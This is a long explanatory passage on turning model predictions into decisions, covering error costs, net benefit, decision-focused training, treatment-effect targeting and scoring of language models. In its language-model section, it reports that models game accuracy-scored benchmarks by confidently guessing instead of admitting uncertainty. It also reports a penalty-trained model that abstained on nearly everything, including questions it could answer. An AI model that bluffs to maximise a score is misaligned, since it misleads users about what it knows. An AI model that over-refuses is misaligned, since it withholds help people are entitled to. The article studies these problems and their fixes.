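Model B makes more than twice as many mistakes as model A but does less than half as much harm. Someone who chose by accuracy would pick model A, and would even prefer treating nobody to using model B. The right choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as k false alarms, model A does as much harm as 60k + 10 false alarms and model B as much as 10k + 150, which are equal at k = 2.8. A clinic that considers a miss only twice as bad as a false alarm should use model A.

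This problem is much older than machine learning. In 1884, John Finley of the US Army's Signal Corps reported that his tornado forecasts were about 97% accurate. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98% of the time. Finley had correctly forecast 28 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms. In the same year, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed scoring such forecasts by their profit, counting a gain for each tornado correctly forecast and a loss for each false alarm. By that measure, Finley's forecasts were better than no forecasts if the gain from a correct warning was more than about 2.6 times the loss from a false alarm.

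The same arithmetic applies to Epic's first sepsis model. In the Michigan study, it caught 843 cases and raised about 6,100 false alarms. It was right about 80% of the time, while never raising an alert would have been right 93% of the time. The alerts were still worth having if catching one case justified seven false alarms. But if alerts could help only the 183 patients whom clinicians hadn't already treated in time, helping one of them would have to justify about 37 alerts for other patients.

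### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical statisticians now use a measure much like Peirce's, called net benefit. For n patients, with TP the number of ill patients treated and FP the number of healthy patients treated,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

The factor p*/(1 − p*) equals C_FP/C_FN, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as correctly treated patients. At a threshold of 10% the factor is 1/9:

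Model A: 0.040 − 0.010/9 = 0.039

Model B: 0.090 − 0.150/9 = 0.073

Using model B is as good as finding 73 ill patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms, while using model A is as good as finding 39. A perfect model would score 0.1, and treating nobody scores 0. Multiplying each score by 9,000 gives the saving compared with treating nobody, which is 350 for model A and 660 for model B, as in the table.

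Doctors may disagree about the threshold, and so may patients. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed plotting net benefit against every threshold a reasonable person might choose, which they called a decision curve. Here are some points on the two models' curves, showing net benefit per 1,000 patients. Treating nobody scores 0 at every threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms equal to one miss | Model A | Model B | Treat everybody |
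|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 39.5 | 82.1 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 9 | 38.9 | 73.3 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 37.5 | 52.5 | −125 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 35.7 | 25.7 | −286 |
| 50% | 1 | 30 | −60 | −800 |

The curves cross at about 26%. The hospital can adopt model B without settling the disagreement if everyone involved would choose a threshold between 5% and 20%, but not if opinions range from 10% to 40%. Models A and B give only yes-or-no answers, so their counts of true and false alarms stay the same in every row. If a model predicts probabilities instead, raising the threshold also reduces the number of patients it flags, so both counts change along the curve.

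At the 50% threshold in the last row, net benefit is a model's accuracy minus the accuracy of treating nobody. For model A, that is 93% − 90%, or 30 per 1,000. Accuracy therefore corresponds to only one point on the decision curve, at a threshold no doctor would choose for most serious illnesses.

### What AUC and calibration leave out

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, while the AUC ignores how bad each one is. It measures only how often an ill patient scores higher than a healthy one, with ties counted as half. Model A has an AUC of 0.69 and model B has 0.87, so every clinic that chose by AUC would pick model B, including the one that considers a miss only twice as bad as a false alarm and would do better with model A.

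The AUC also doesn't depend on the size of the predictions. If a model's predictions were exactly a tenth of each patient's true risk, it would rank patients as well as any model could. But a doctor who trusted those predictions and treated only patients with a predicted risk above 10% would treat nobody.

Calibration rules out that mistake but doesn't make a model informative. A model that predicts a 10% risk for all 1,000 patients is perfectly calibrated and can't help the doctor choose among them.

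Calibration does let people who weigh unnecessary treatment against missed illness differently use the same predictions. Among patients with a calibrated score of s, a share s are ill, so the derivation of p* applies to each such group, and a doctor makes the best use of the scores by treating patients who score above p*. A clinic deciding on a cheap blood test can use a threshold of 2%, while a surgeon uses 40%. A model that outputs only yes or no has one such weighting built in, and its users can't change it.

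To get calibrated predictions, developers train with a loss that is lowest, on average, when the prediction equals the true probability. Statisticians call such a loss strictly proper, and squared error is one example. If the true risk is q and the model predicts p, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q. Squared error also measures how well a prediction serves a particular mix of users. Suppose each user acts when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold t, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and receives a penalty of t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. The squared error of a prediction is then exactly twice the average penalty. A low squared error therefore means a model is good for these users on average, but it may still be poor for a clinic with a threshold of 10%.

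### Costs that vary and places that run out

Costs often differ from case to case. Suppose a bank can stop any fraudulent card payment by checking it manually, at a cost of $10, and a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment. The bank should check a payment when the probability of fraud times the amount is more than $10. The threshold is 20% for a $50 payment and 0.2% for a $5,000 one. A model that catches 95 of 100 frauds may still save the bank little money if the other five are the largest. The threshold formula still works if the bank uses each payment's own costs, but the number of errors is a poor measure of the money saved.

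If the extra-care programme has fewer places than there are patients above the threshold, the hospital should fill them in order of expected gain, pC_FN − (1 − p)C_FP. When C_FN and C_FP are the same for every patient, this order is the same as ranking them by risk, and the cutoff is wherever the places run out.

Suppose the hospital can treat only 50 of the 1,000 patients. Model A flags exactly 50 people, of whom 40 are ill. Model B flags 240, of whom 90 are ill. If model B doesn't rank the people it flags, the hospital has to choose 50 of them at random, and about 19 will be ill. Model A is therefore the better model here, although it did more than twice as much harm when the hospital could treat everyone. The AUC isn't much help either, because most of the pairs it counts are pairs of patients who would never get a place.

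### Whether to put the costs into training

So far, the costs have come in after training, when someone chooses a threshold. A developer who knows the costs beforehand could instead build them into the loss by giving more weight to the cases that are worse to get wrong. With the usual logarithmic loss, a prediction p then costs −w₁ log p for an ill patient and −w₀ log(1 − p) for a healthy one. If a patient's true risk is q, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is

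p_w(q) = w₁q / [w₁q + w₀(1 − q)]

With weights of 9 and 1, a patient with a 10% risk gets a prediction of 50%. A cutoff of 50% in the weighted model therefore selects the same patients as a cutoff of 10% in an unweighted one. If both models learned every patient's risk exactly, the hospital could use either. In practice, models learn imperfectly, and the weights affect what they learn.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on two standard image-recognition tasks when their training reflected how much each kind of mistake mattered than when their predictions were adjusted for this afterwards. They trained one type of neural network to recognise conditions in chest X-rays and another to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR benchmark. In each experiment, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. They trained each network five times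 with the weights and five times without, and adjusted the unweighted predictions afterwards with the multi-class version of the formula above. They compared the two methods by the weighted loss on test images, where lower is better.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Trained with weights | Trained without, then adjusted | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
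| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (shadows on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, among 10 classes of photograph | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees, among 100 classes | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

The networks trained on the weighted loss did worse on that loss than the adjusted networks in every row. Except for infiltration, even the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted runs. The final classifications improved less than the probabilities. A weighted score for correct classifications rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and from 0.960 to 0.969 for maple trees, and stayed the same for enlarged hearts and infiltration.

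Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that a loss function determines both what to predict for a given risk and how much the training process gains by estimating that risk more precisely. Weights of 99 to 1 set the right prediction for each risk but reduce the gain from estimating the risk precisely. Under the formula, a patient with a 30% risk should get a prediction of 97.7% and one with a 60% risk should get 99.3%. These predictions are so close that a network reduces its loss very little by learning to tell such patients apart. The weighted loss does reward finer distinctions among patients at very low risk, and the researchers allow that weighting might work well where the patterns are easy to learn.

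Developers still have reason to account for costs, since weighted training did significantly better than unweighted training without any adjustment. The results also fit older work. In 2001 the computer scientist Charles Elkan conjectured that adding costs to training might make little difference if the decisions already took them into account. A 2022 study by Toon Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that including costs in the decision mattered more than the stage at which they were introduced. Autor and colleagues go further, saying that weighting can do harm, but their evidence comes from image classifiers and mostly from one extreme cost ratio.

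### Training a model on its decisions

Many organisations have to choose among routes, schedules or stock levels, and a false-alarm cost doesn't describe such choices well. Decision-focused learning trains a model on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed the best-known loss of this kind. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the predicted ones, and w*(c) the best decision if the costs are c. Then

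decision loss = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)

Regret is how much worse the chosen decision turns out than the best decision in hindsight. Suppose a driver can take a main road, which always takes 60 minutes, or a back road, which will take 54 minutes today. One model predicts 63 minutes for the back road, an error of only 9 minutes, but the driver therefore takes the main road and loses 6 minutes. Another model predicts 20 minutes, an error of 34 minutes, yet the driver takes the back road and loses no time.

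*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mo Liu, 2026) shows how the same thing can happen to a model fitted to many trips. One route has a fixed cost, and the cost of the other depends on a condition x, such as the weather. This cost follows a curve as x changes, but the model is a straight line. Drivers who followed the line with the best overall fit would switch routes at x = 4, although they should switch near x = 1. Another line fits the data much worse but puts the switch close to the right point. More data from trips with x above 4 would mostly improve the fit where the right choice is already obvious, so it is better to collect data near x = 1.

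The straight line can't be right everywhere, so it helps to make it right where the decision changes. According to Liu, training on the decision loss can do better than ordinary training when the model is too simple to represent the true pattern, but ordinary training tends to learn faster when the model can represent it. This is because the decision loss doesn't use most of the information in the data. It changes only when a prediction crosses the point where a different decision becomes best. That also makes it hard to minimise, because models are usually trained through small changes that reduce the loss, and a small change to a prediction usually leaves the decision loss unchanged. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a smoother substitute.

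This may partly reconcile decision-focused learning with the X-ray results. Large neural networks can represent very complicated patterns, so trading accuracy in one region for accuracy in another helps them less. They can still lead to worse decisions if learning useful distinctions among patients barely reduces the training loss.

For some decisions, developers have to change what the model predicts. Suppose a newsagent buys each copy of a newspaper for $1 and sells it for $4. An unsold copy costs it $1 and a missed sale costs it $4 − $1 = $3, so the doctor's formula gives a threshold of 25%. The newsagent should order another copy as long as the chance of selling it is above 25%, which means stocking up to the 75th percentile of demand. If it ordered the average demand instead, it would usually have too few papers, even if its forecast of that average were perfect.

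The field evidence for decision-aware training comes from marketing. Companies try to keep customers by sending offers to those who seem likely to leave or likely to respond. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* (Lemmens and Gupta, 2020) points out that both methods ignore how much money each customer brings in. Its loss function trains a model to predict the financial effect of making an offer to each customer, and penalises errors according to the profit at stake. The method also chooses how many customers to contact. In two field experiments, it produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models. The experiments measured profits from real customers, which is stronger evidence about decisions than a score on test data. But the method changes the quantity predicted and the size of the campaign as well as the loss, so the loss may not account for all of the gain.

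For a yes-or-no decision with a flexible model, the safer default is to train for calibrated probabilities and apply the costs afterwards. This also lets people with different costs use the same model. A decision-based loss is more promising when the model must be simple or when the costs vary a lot between cases. Developers can compare the two methods by the cost of their decisions on held-out data.

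### Guessing in language models

Most tests of language models score them by accuracy. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. An answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so a model that maximises its score will always guess rather than say "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models still state falsehoods confidently, even after training intended to prevent it, partly because of how they are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They trace the problem's origin to the first stage of training, when models learn by predicting text and can't reliably learn a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, that appears in the text only once or never. But developers then use accuracy to choose among models and training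 methods, and so favour the ones that guess.

The proposed remedy is to deduct L points for a wrong answer, so that

expected score from answering = q − (1 − q)L

This is positive when q > L/(1 + L). The threshold has the same form as the doctor's, with L as the loss from a wrong answer and 1 as the loss from withholding a right one. To make answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t, the test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend that the mainstream benchmarks developers compete on state the penalty in each question.

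A penalty for wrong answers would reverse the ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, o4-mini would score below −0.5 per question, much worse than a program that always answered "I don't know".

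In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stated penalty would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with safeguard |
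|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers from all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models didn't adjust enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found that leading models rarely abstained on school mathematics problems, even when the prompt stated a penalty of 100.

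The models do have usable information about their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained more often as the probability it assigned to its answer fell. It abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. By the formula, that would be the right threshold if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 points.

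Several groups have built the penalty into training, using a program to reward the model's answers. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that rewarding only correct answers quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, whereas a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer preserved it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

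The penalty can also make a model abstain too often. Early in training, a model's attempts at many questions are all wrong answers or abstentions, and abstaining always gets a higher reward than answering wrongly. *KARL* (2026) describes a model that learned from such questions to abstain nearly all the time, before it had found the right answers it was capable of giving.

A model trained with a fixed penalty also learns only one confidence threshold for answering, though a medical question may call for more caution than a pub quiz. Earlier researchers had tried to train a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated, but its behaviour hardly changed with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to how the training method scales rewards. It compares several responses to the same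 question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions, the wrong ones end up with −1 and the abstentions with +1, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. Training therefore mostly lost the information about the size of the penalty.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate training. Across eight benchmarks, when the stated threshold was raised from 10% to 90%, a small model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% stated in the prompt.

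Some tests now penalise guessing. For example, the main index of *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions from business and academic fields, ranks a wrong answer below an abstention. Outside a test, however, users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a single penalty can't reflect how much the harm from mistakes varies. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for instance, does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

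## Baseline risk and treatment effect: who is in danger and who can be helped

The hospital manager's fourth assumption is that a prediction is enough to choose the best action. For the extra-care programme, this would be true if the patients who will have the worst year were also those a nurse's weekly call would help most. Even a well-calibrated spending model can't show whether they are. But some decisions do need only a prediction, and economists have tried to identify them.

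### Umbrellas and rain dances

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) describe two decisions about rain. A person facing a drought is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Another person sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. This person already knows what an umbrella does, so they need only the chance of rain.

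Let a be the action, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The term ∂π/∂a is the direct benefit of the action. For an umbrella, this benefit depends on how much it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The rest is the benefit of changing Y, which depends on the causal effect ∂Y/∂a. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the causal part is zero and a prediction is enough. A rain dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain, so only the causal part matters. The nurse's calls are like the rain dance because their purpose is to change the patient's health.

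Kleinberg and colleagues argue that umbrella problems are common, with hip and knee replacement as their main example. About 500,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, have one of these operations each year. Each operation costs roughly $15,000 and requires months of painful recovery. The benefit builds up over the rest of the patient's life, so an operation on someone who dies within the year is futile. The researchers trained a model on 65,395 patients to predict death between 1 and 12 months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month, which the operation itself might have caused, so that they could treat the remaining deaths as unaffected by surgery.

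In that period, 4.2% of patients died, but among the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, 43.5% did. (The paper's text gives 56%, but the 43.5% in its table fits the other numbers better.) The researchers simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients. Medicare would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

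Wang and colleagues reply that umbrella problems are rare. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages on decision-making algorithms and found no problem in which anyone could identify the best intervention without modelling causes. They object that the surgery model treats patients with the same risk of death as if they would gain equally from a new joint. But a patient who survives the year may have severe complications, and some patients would accept a risk that others would refuse. For every futile operation avoided, about four people would have to wait because of a wrong prediction. Wang and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker if Medicare acts only on the riskiest 1%.

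Kleinberg and colleagues had checked one version of this objection by comparing how often patients had seen doctors for joint pain or had physiotherapy or injections. The rates were not significantly higher for high-risk patients than for low-risk patients, so high-risk patients didn't seem to have more to gain. The example is convincing for patients with a few months to live, who have little time to benefit from a new knee, but it doesn't show which of the other patients would benefit most.

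Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, give hospital discharge as another case where prediction may be enough, since sending patients home doesn't usually change the course of their disease. They add that developers should state this assumption, because it can fail. It probably failed for the pneumonia patients with asthma, who seem to have survived because hospitals put them in intensive care.

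### Two rules for choosing whom to help

Suppose a college can offer extra support to some of its students and wants fewer of them to drop out. Like the pneumonia patients, each student has two potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be 1 if the student would drop out with support, and Y(0) be 1 if the student would drop out without it. The conditional average treatment effect is the average difference that support makes among students with features x:

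τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

It is negative when support prevents dropouts, so the benefit is −τ(x). The college could follow either of two rules:

Risk rule: support a student if E[Y(0) | x] is high

Effect rule: support a student if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x] is high

If Y is a good outcome, such as renewing an application for financial aid, the benefit is τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] itself, and the effect rule is to treat people for whom it is high. Three invented students show how far the rules can diverge.

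| | Dropout risk without support | Dropout risk with support | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A, who plans to move to another city | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Student B, who is failing a course | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Student C, who is doing well | 10% | 9% | 1 point |

If the college has one place, the risk rule gives it to student A and the effect rule to student B. With 100 students of each kind and 100 places, the risk rule would prevent 2 dropouts and the effect rule 20. Predicting dropout more accurately wouldn't help, because the risk rule already uses the correct risks.

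The risk rule works if support removes the same proportion of everyone's risk. If it removed a fifth of each student's risk, the three risks would fall by 18, 10 and 2 points, and both rules would choose student A. But the college would need evidence that support works this way.

That evidence is hard to get because the college sees only one of each student's two outcomes. Developers can compare a predicted dropout with what happened to that student, but they have nothing to compare with a predicted effect. Past records are a poor substitute, since staff chose whom to support, often for reasons they didn't write down. A randomised trial avoids this problem. If a coin decides who gets support, supported and unsupported students with the same features differ only by chance, and

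τ(x) = E[Y | x, supported] − E[Y | x, not supported]

The equation also requires that supporting one student doesn't affect the others. Coaching for jobseekers could break this condition if a coached applicant gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone in the comparison group.

### Customers who leave and students who need a reminder

Companies usually try to reduce churn, the loss of customers, by predicting who is most likely to leave and sending those people an offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two randomised field experiments to test whether these are the right people to target. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza used the results to estimate how much each kind of customer responds to the offer.

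According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*, targeting customers by their sensitivity to the offer instead of their risk lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Targeting the riskiest customers sometimes raised churn. Grewal explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that these comparisons are simulations on the experiments' data, not results from separate campaigns run under each rule.

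An offer can drive people away by reminding them of what they pay. In an earlier randomised study by Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher, a South American phone company contacted some customers to encourage them to switch to a better plan. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* reports that, among 65,000 customers, churn was 10% for those contacted and 6% for the others. Customers with falling or erratic usage were especially likely to leave. A company can't foresee this effect from a churn score, because the score predicts what customers do when nobody contacts them.

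The clearest comparison of the two rules outside marketing comes from the City University of New York, where students must renew their federal financial aid applications every year. In 2017 and 2018, the university and the behavioural-science organisation ideas42 randomly chose community college students to get text messages and emails encouraging them to renew before a priority deadline. Other students got only the college's usual emails. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) analyses the two trials, which included over 53,000 students. The messages raised the share who filed on time by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 (from 37% to 43%) and by 12.1 points in 2018 (from 38% to 50%).

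Athey and colleagues then asked which students the university should have contacted if it could reach only some of them. The best policy started with students who had an intermediate chance of filing on their own and left those with a low chance until last. Targeting the students most likely to file also did well, but targeting those least likely to file, an obvious choice, did very badly. Many of the least responsive students had already left college by the time the messages went out. The researchers suggest that a reminder works best on people who need only a small push to finish.

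The trials show that a college could predict which students were unlikely to file, send them the reminders, and get much less from its budget than if it had not targeted them. They don't show that the neediest students are beyond help, because a text message is a weak intervention. A student who has lost touch with the college might respond to a visit or an emergency grant.

### Why a risk score can still win

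Ranking people by treatment effect would always be best if analysts knew the effects, but they have to estimate them, and the estimates are noisy. An estimated effect is the difference between two estimated rates, so it has the sampling error of both. Organisations also often have plenty of data on people they didn't treat but only small experiments.

*When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2026) gives an example in which an advert raises one person's chance of buying from 20% to about 29%, and another's from 10% to about 15.5%. The effects differ by 3.7 percentage points, but the chances of buying without the advert differ by 10. If the estimates all have a typical error of 3 points, an analyst who ranks the two people by estimated effect will get the order wrong 19% of the time. An analyst who ranks them by their estimated chance of buying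 without the advert will get it wrong only 1% of the time, even though the effect is the quantity that matters.

Athey and colleagues encountered this problem with the student-aid data. They estimated effects with a causal forest, which builds thousands of decision trees that split students into groups with different responses to the messages. It estimates a new student's effect by comparing treated and untreated students who often fall into the same groups as that student. In 2017, sending messages to the half of students with the highest estimates would have captured about 68% of the benefit of contacting everyone, against 50% for a random half. The researchers' preferred policy captured around 75%. A simple model that started from each student's predicted chance of filing, and assumed the messages changed everyone's odds by the same factor, also did substantially better than the forest.

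Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a threshold model to explain why such a simple method can work. In their analogy, a guest at a pool party is allowed to push one person in and wants to soak somebody who would otherwise stay dry. Pushing someone sitting far from the water achieves nothing. Someone at the edge needs only a tap, but may be about to jump in anyway.

In the model, the outcome is something that treatment encourages, such as a purchase. It happens when μ(x) + ε is above zero, where μ(x) is how close a person with features x is to the edge and ε is everything that nobody can predict. Treatment is a push of strength δ. If F is the cumulative distribution of ε, and ε is as likely to be positive as negative, then

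baseline probability = F(μ(x))

treatment effect = F(μ(x) + δ) − F(μ(x))

The effect is largest when μ(x) = −δ/2, so that treatment moves the person from δ/2 below the threshold to δ/2 above it. The baseline probability is then a little below 50%. With the most common choice of F, treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If it doubles them, a baseline of 10% rises to 18%, one of 50% to 67%, and one of 90% to 95%, which are increases of 8, 17 and 5 percentage points. The effect peaks at a baseline of 41%.

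The best order therefore depends on where people are on this curve. Few people respond to an advert by buying, so nearly everyone is below the peak and the advertiser should start with the likeliest buyers. If most customers would renew a subscription anyway, the company should start with those least likely to renew. When people fall on both sides of the peak, as the New York students seem to have done, those nearest the peak should come first. For a weak treatment, ranking people by how close their baseline is to 50% approximates the best order fairly well and needs no experiment.

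The researchers simulated a population with baselines from 10% to 80% and scored each ranking from 0% (no better than choosing at random) to 100% (the best possible order). Treating the highest baselines first scored 25%, and treating those closest to 50% first scored 88%. An experiment with 150 treated people, used only to estimate δ, raised the score to 99%. Estimating the effect separately for each of 50 groups needed about 650,000 treated people to match that score.

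These results favour the baseline because everyone in the simulation got the same push. When the researchers let people with the same baseline respond differently, so that the baseline explained only a quarter of the variation in effects, the 150-person method scored 50%, and separate estimates did better than it from about 1,600 treated people. With a push four times as strong, ranking by closeness to 50% did slightly worse than choosing at random. Ascarza's customers probably also responded differently at the same baseline, since their risk and responsiveness were nearly unrelated and the offer backfired for some.

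### The advertising experiment

Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested these ideas on data from Criteo, an online advertising company, which had randomly assigned 85% of about 14 million users to see adverts. Of the users assigned adverts, 4.9% visited the advertiser's website, compared with 3.8% of the others. They trained a baseline model on 1.5 million untreated users, estimated effects from experiments of various sizes, and scored the rankings on held-out users. The table shows how many extra visits per 1,000 users each ranking would produce if the advertiser showed adverts only to the top 1% or the top half. The effect estimates come from the best of three methods.

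| Ranking | Treated users in the experiment | Adverts for top 1% | Adverts for top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest baseline first | None | 0.29 | 10.23 |
| Baseline closest to 50% first | None | 0.61 | 10.23 |
| Baseline, reordered using the experiment | 1 million | 0.63 | 10.23 |
| Highest estimated effect first | 1,000 | 0.66 | 8.48 |
| Highest estimated effect first | 1 million | 1.73 | 10.14 |
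| Highest estimated effect first | 8.3 million | 1.83 | 10.19 |

For the narrow campaign, an experiment with a million treated users nearly tripled the value of the adverts. For the broad campaign, even an experiment with 8.3 million treated users brought no detectable gain, and a small experiment made the ranking clearly worse.

The likely reason is that a new ranking matters only if it moves people across the cutoff between those who get adverts and those who don't. If the estimated effects depart only slightly from the average effect at each baseline, the gain from using them is proportional to

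Var(true effect) − E[(estimated effect − true effect)²]

with both terms calculated among people at the cutoff who have the same average effect given their baselines. The variance is what the baseline misses, and the squared error is the price of trying to learn it. Half of Criteo's users had a baseline of 0.3% or less. The cutoff for a broad campaign therefore falls among people who almost never visit, whose effects are all tiny and hard to tell apart. For a narrow campaign, it falls among people whom adverts can influence to very different degrees. The researchers couldn't observe true effects, so this explanation fits the results but isn't proven.

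An extra-care programme with places for 3% of patients is a narrow campaign, which is some reason to estimate individual effects. But the hospital has far fewer patients than Criteo has users, and nobody knows whether a nurse's calls work like an advert. Its first small trial would be most useful for learning how the average benefit changes with baseline risk. If the hospital later estimates individual effects, it should compare ranking patients by risk with ranking them by estimated effect, using held-out trial patients and the number of places it has.

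### When there are several ways to help

So far, the college has had only one kind of support to offer. If it had several, it would have to decide which one each student needs, and a dropout score may not help much with that. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of students who struggle because they work too many hours and others who struggle because they never learned the calculus their courses require. Financial aid would help the first group, and tutoring would help the second. Midterm grades might predict very well who will leave, but they wouldn't distinguish between the two groups.

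Their model can be worked through with 160 students, who stay only if they have both enough time and enough calculus.

| | Number of students | What would keep them |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 90 | Nothing needed |
| Overworked only | 30 | Financial aid |
| Short of calculus only | 30 | Tutoring |
| Both problems | 10 | Aid and tutoring |

Suppose the college can measure only one thing about each student and offer each only one kind of help. A perfect dropout score would flag 70 students. If the college tutored all of them, it would keep 30 and waste 40 courses of tutoring. If it asked students about their jobs instead, it would find 40 who are overworked. Giving those 40 financial aid would also keep 30 students, with 30 fewer interventions. Yet the question about jobs predicts dropout less accurately, because it misses the 30 students whose only problem is calculus.

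Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this for binary problems and outcomes. If no single action would fix the outcome for everyone, and an action costs less than a good outcome is worth, then some other measurement is more useful for choosing actions than a perfect prediction of the outcome. Predicting the outcome is best at every action cost only when one action works for everyone.

The theorem compares an outcome score with the best imaginable measurement, which a college may be unable to make. It also assumes that the college knows how each problem leads to dropping out, which is often the hardest part to learn. An outcome score can still be useful alongside other information. For example, if none of the 160 students had both problems, a college that knew who would drop out and who lacked only calculus could work out that the remaining dropouts needed financial aid.

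The choice of what to predict can also limit which actions an institution considers. Wang and colleagues argue that predicting missed court dates suits a court deciding whom to jail. It doesn't help the court discover why people miss their dates, or that a reminder might be enough. Everyone knows that jail keeps a defendant from fleeing, but someone has to test reminders to find out how well they work.

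### Helping the worst-off and helping most

Choosing the students with the largest treatment effects keeps the most students in college. Whether that should be the aim is a moral question that can't be settled with a risk model or a trial. A college might believe that it owes more to the students in the most trouble, even if it can do less for them. Governments often give priority by risk. For example, *From fair predictions to just decisions?* describes the use of family records in New Zealand to identify newborns at high risk of maltreatment, who then get priority for preventive services.

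The two views disagree about how to value a benefit, but both depend on how large it is. Support lowers student A's dropout risk by 2 points and student B's by 20. To choose student A because of greater need, the college must value each point of reduction for student A more than ten times as highly as a point for student B. People can debate that weighting only if someone has estimated both effects. If support did nothing for student A, giving it to that student would be hard to defend as help for the worst-off.

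Baseline risk is also a crude measure of who is worst off. Student A may be leaving for a better life in another city, while student C lives in poverty and passes every exam. A college that wants to favour disadvantaged students should define disadvantage and measure it directly, rather than infer it from a dropout score.

Maximising benefit can also face moral objections. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to give donor kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life from them. The proposal failed, partly because its predictions had an AUC of only 0.68. Wang and colleagues also point out that health workers were among the first Americans to get COVID-19 vaccines, partly in recognition of the danger they had faced, a reason that neither a risk score nor an effect estimate would have included.

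### Learning from randomised actions

Many programmes have more eligible people than places. If a college fills such a programme by drawing lots among the eligible students, it gets a randomised trial at little extra cost. Wang and colleagues recommend partial lotteries for a different reason, to acknowledge how poorly anyone can predict success.

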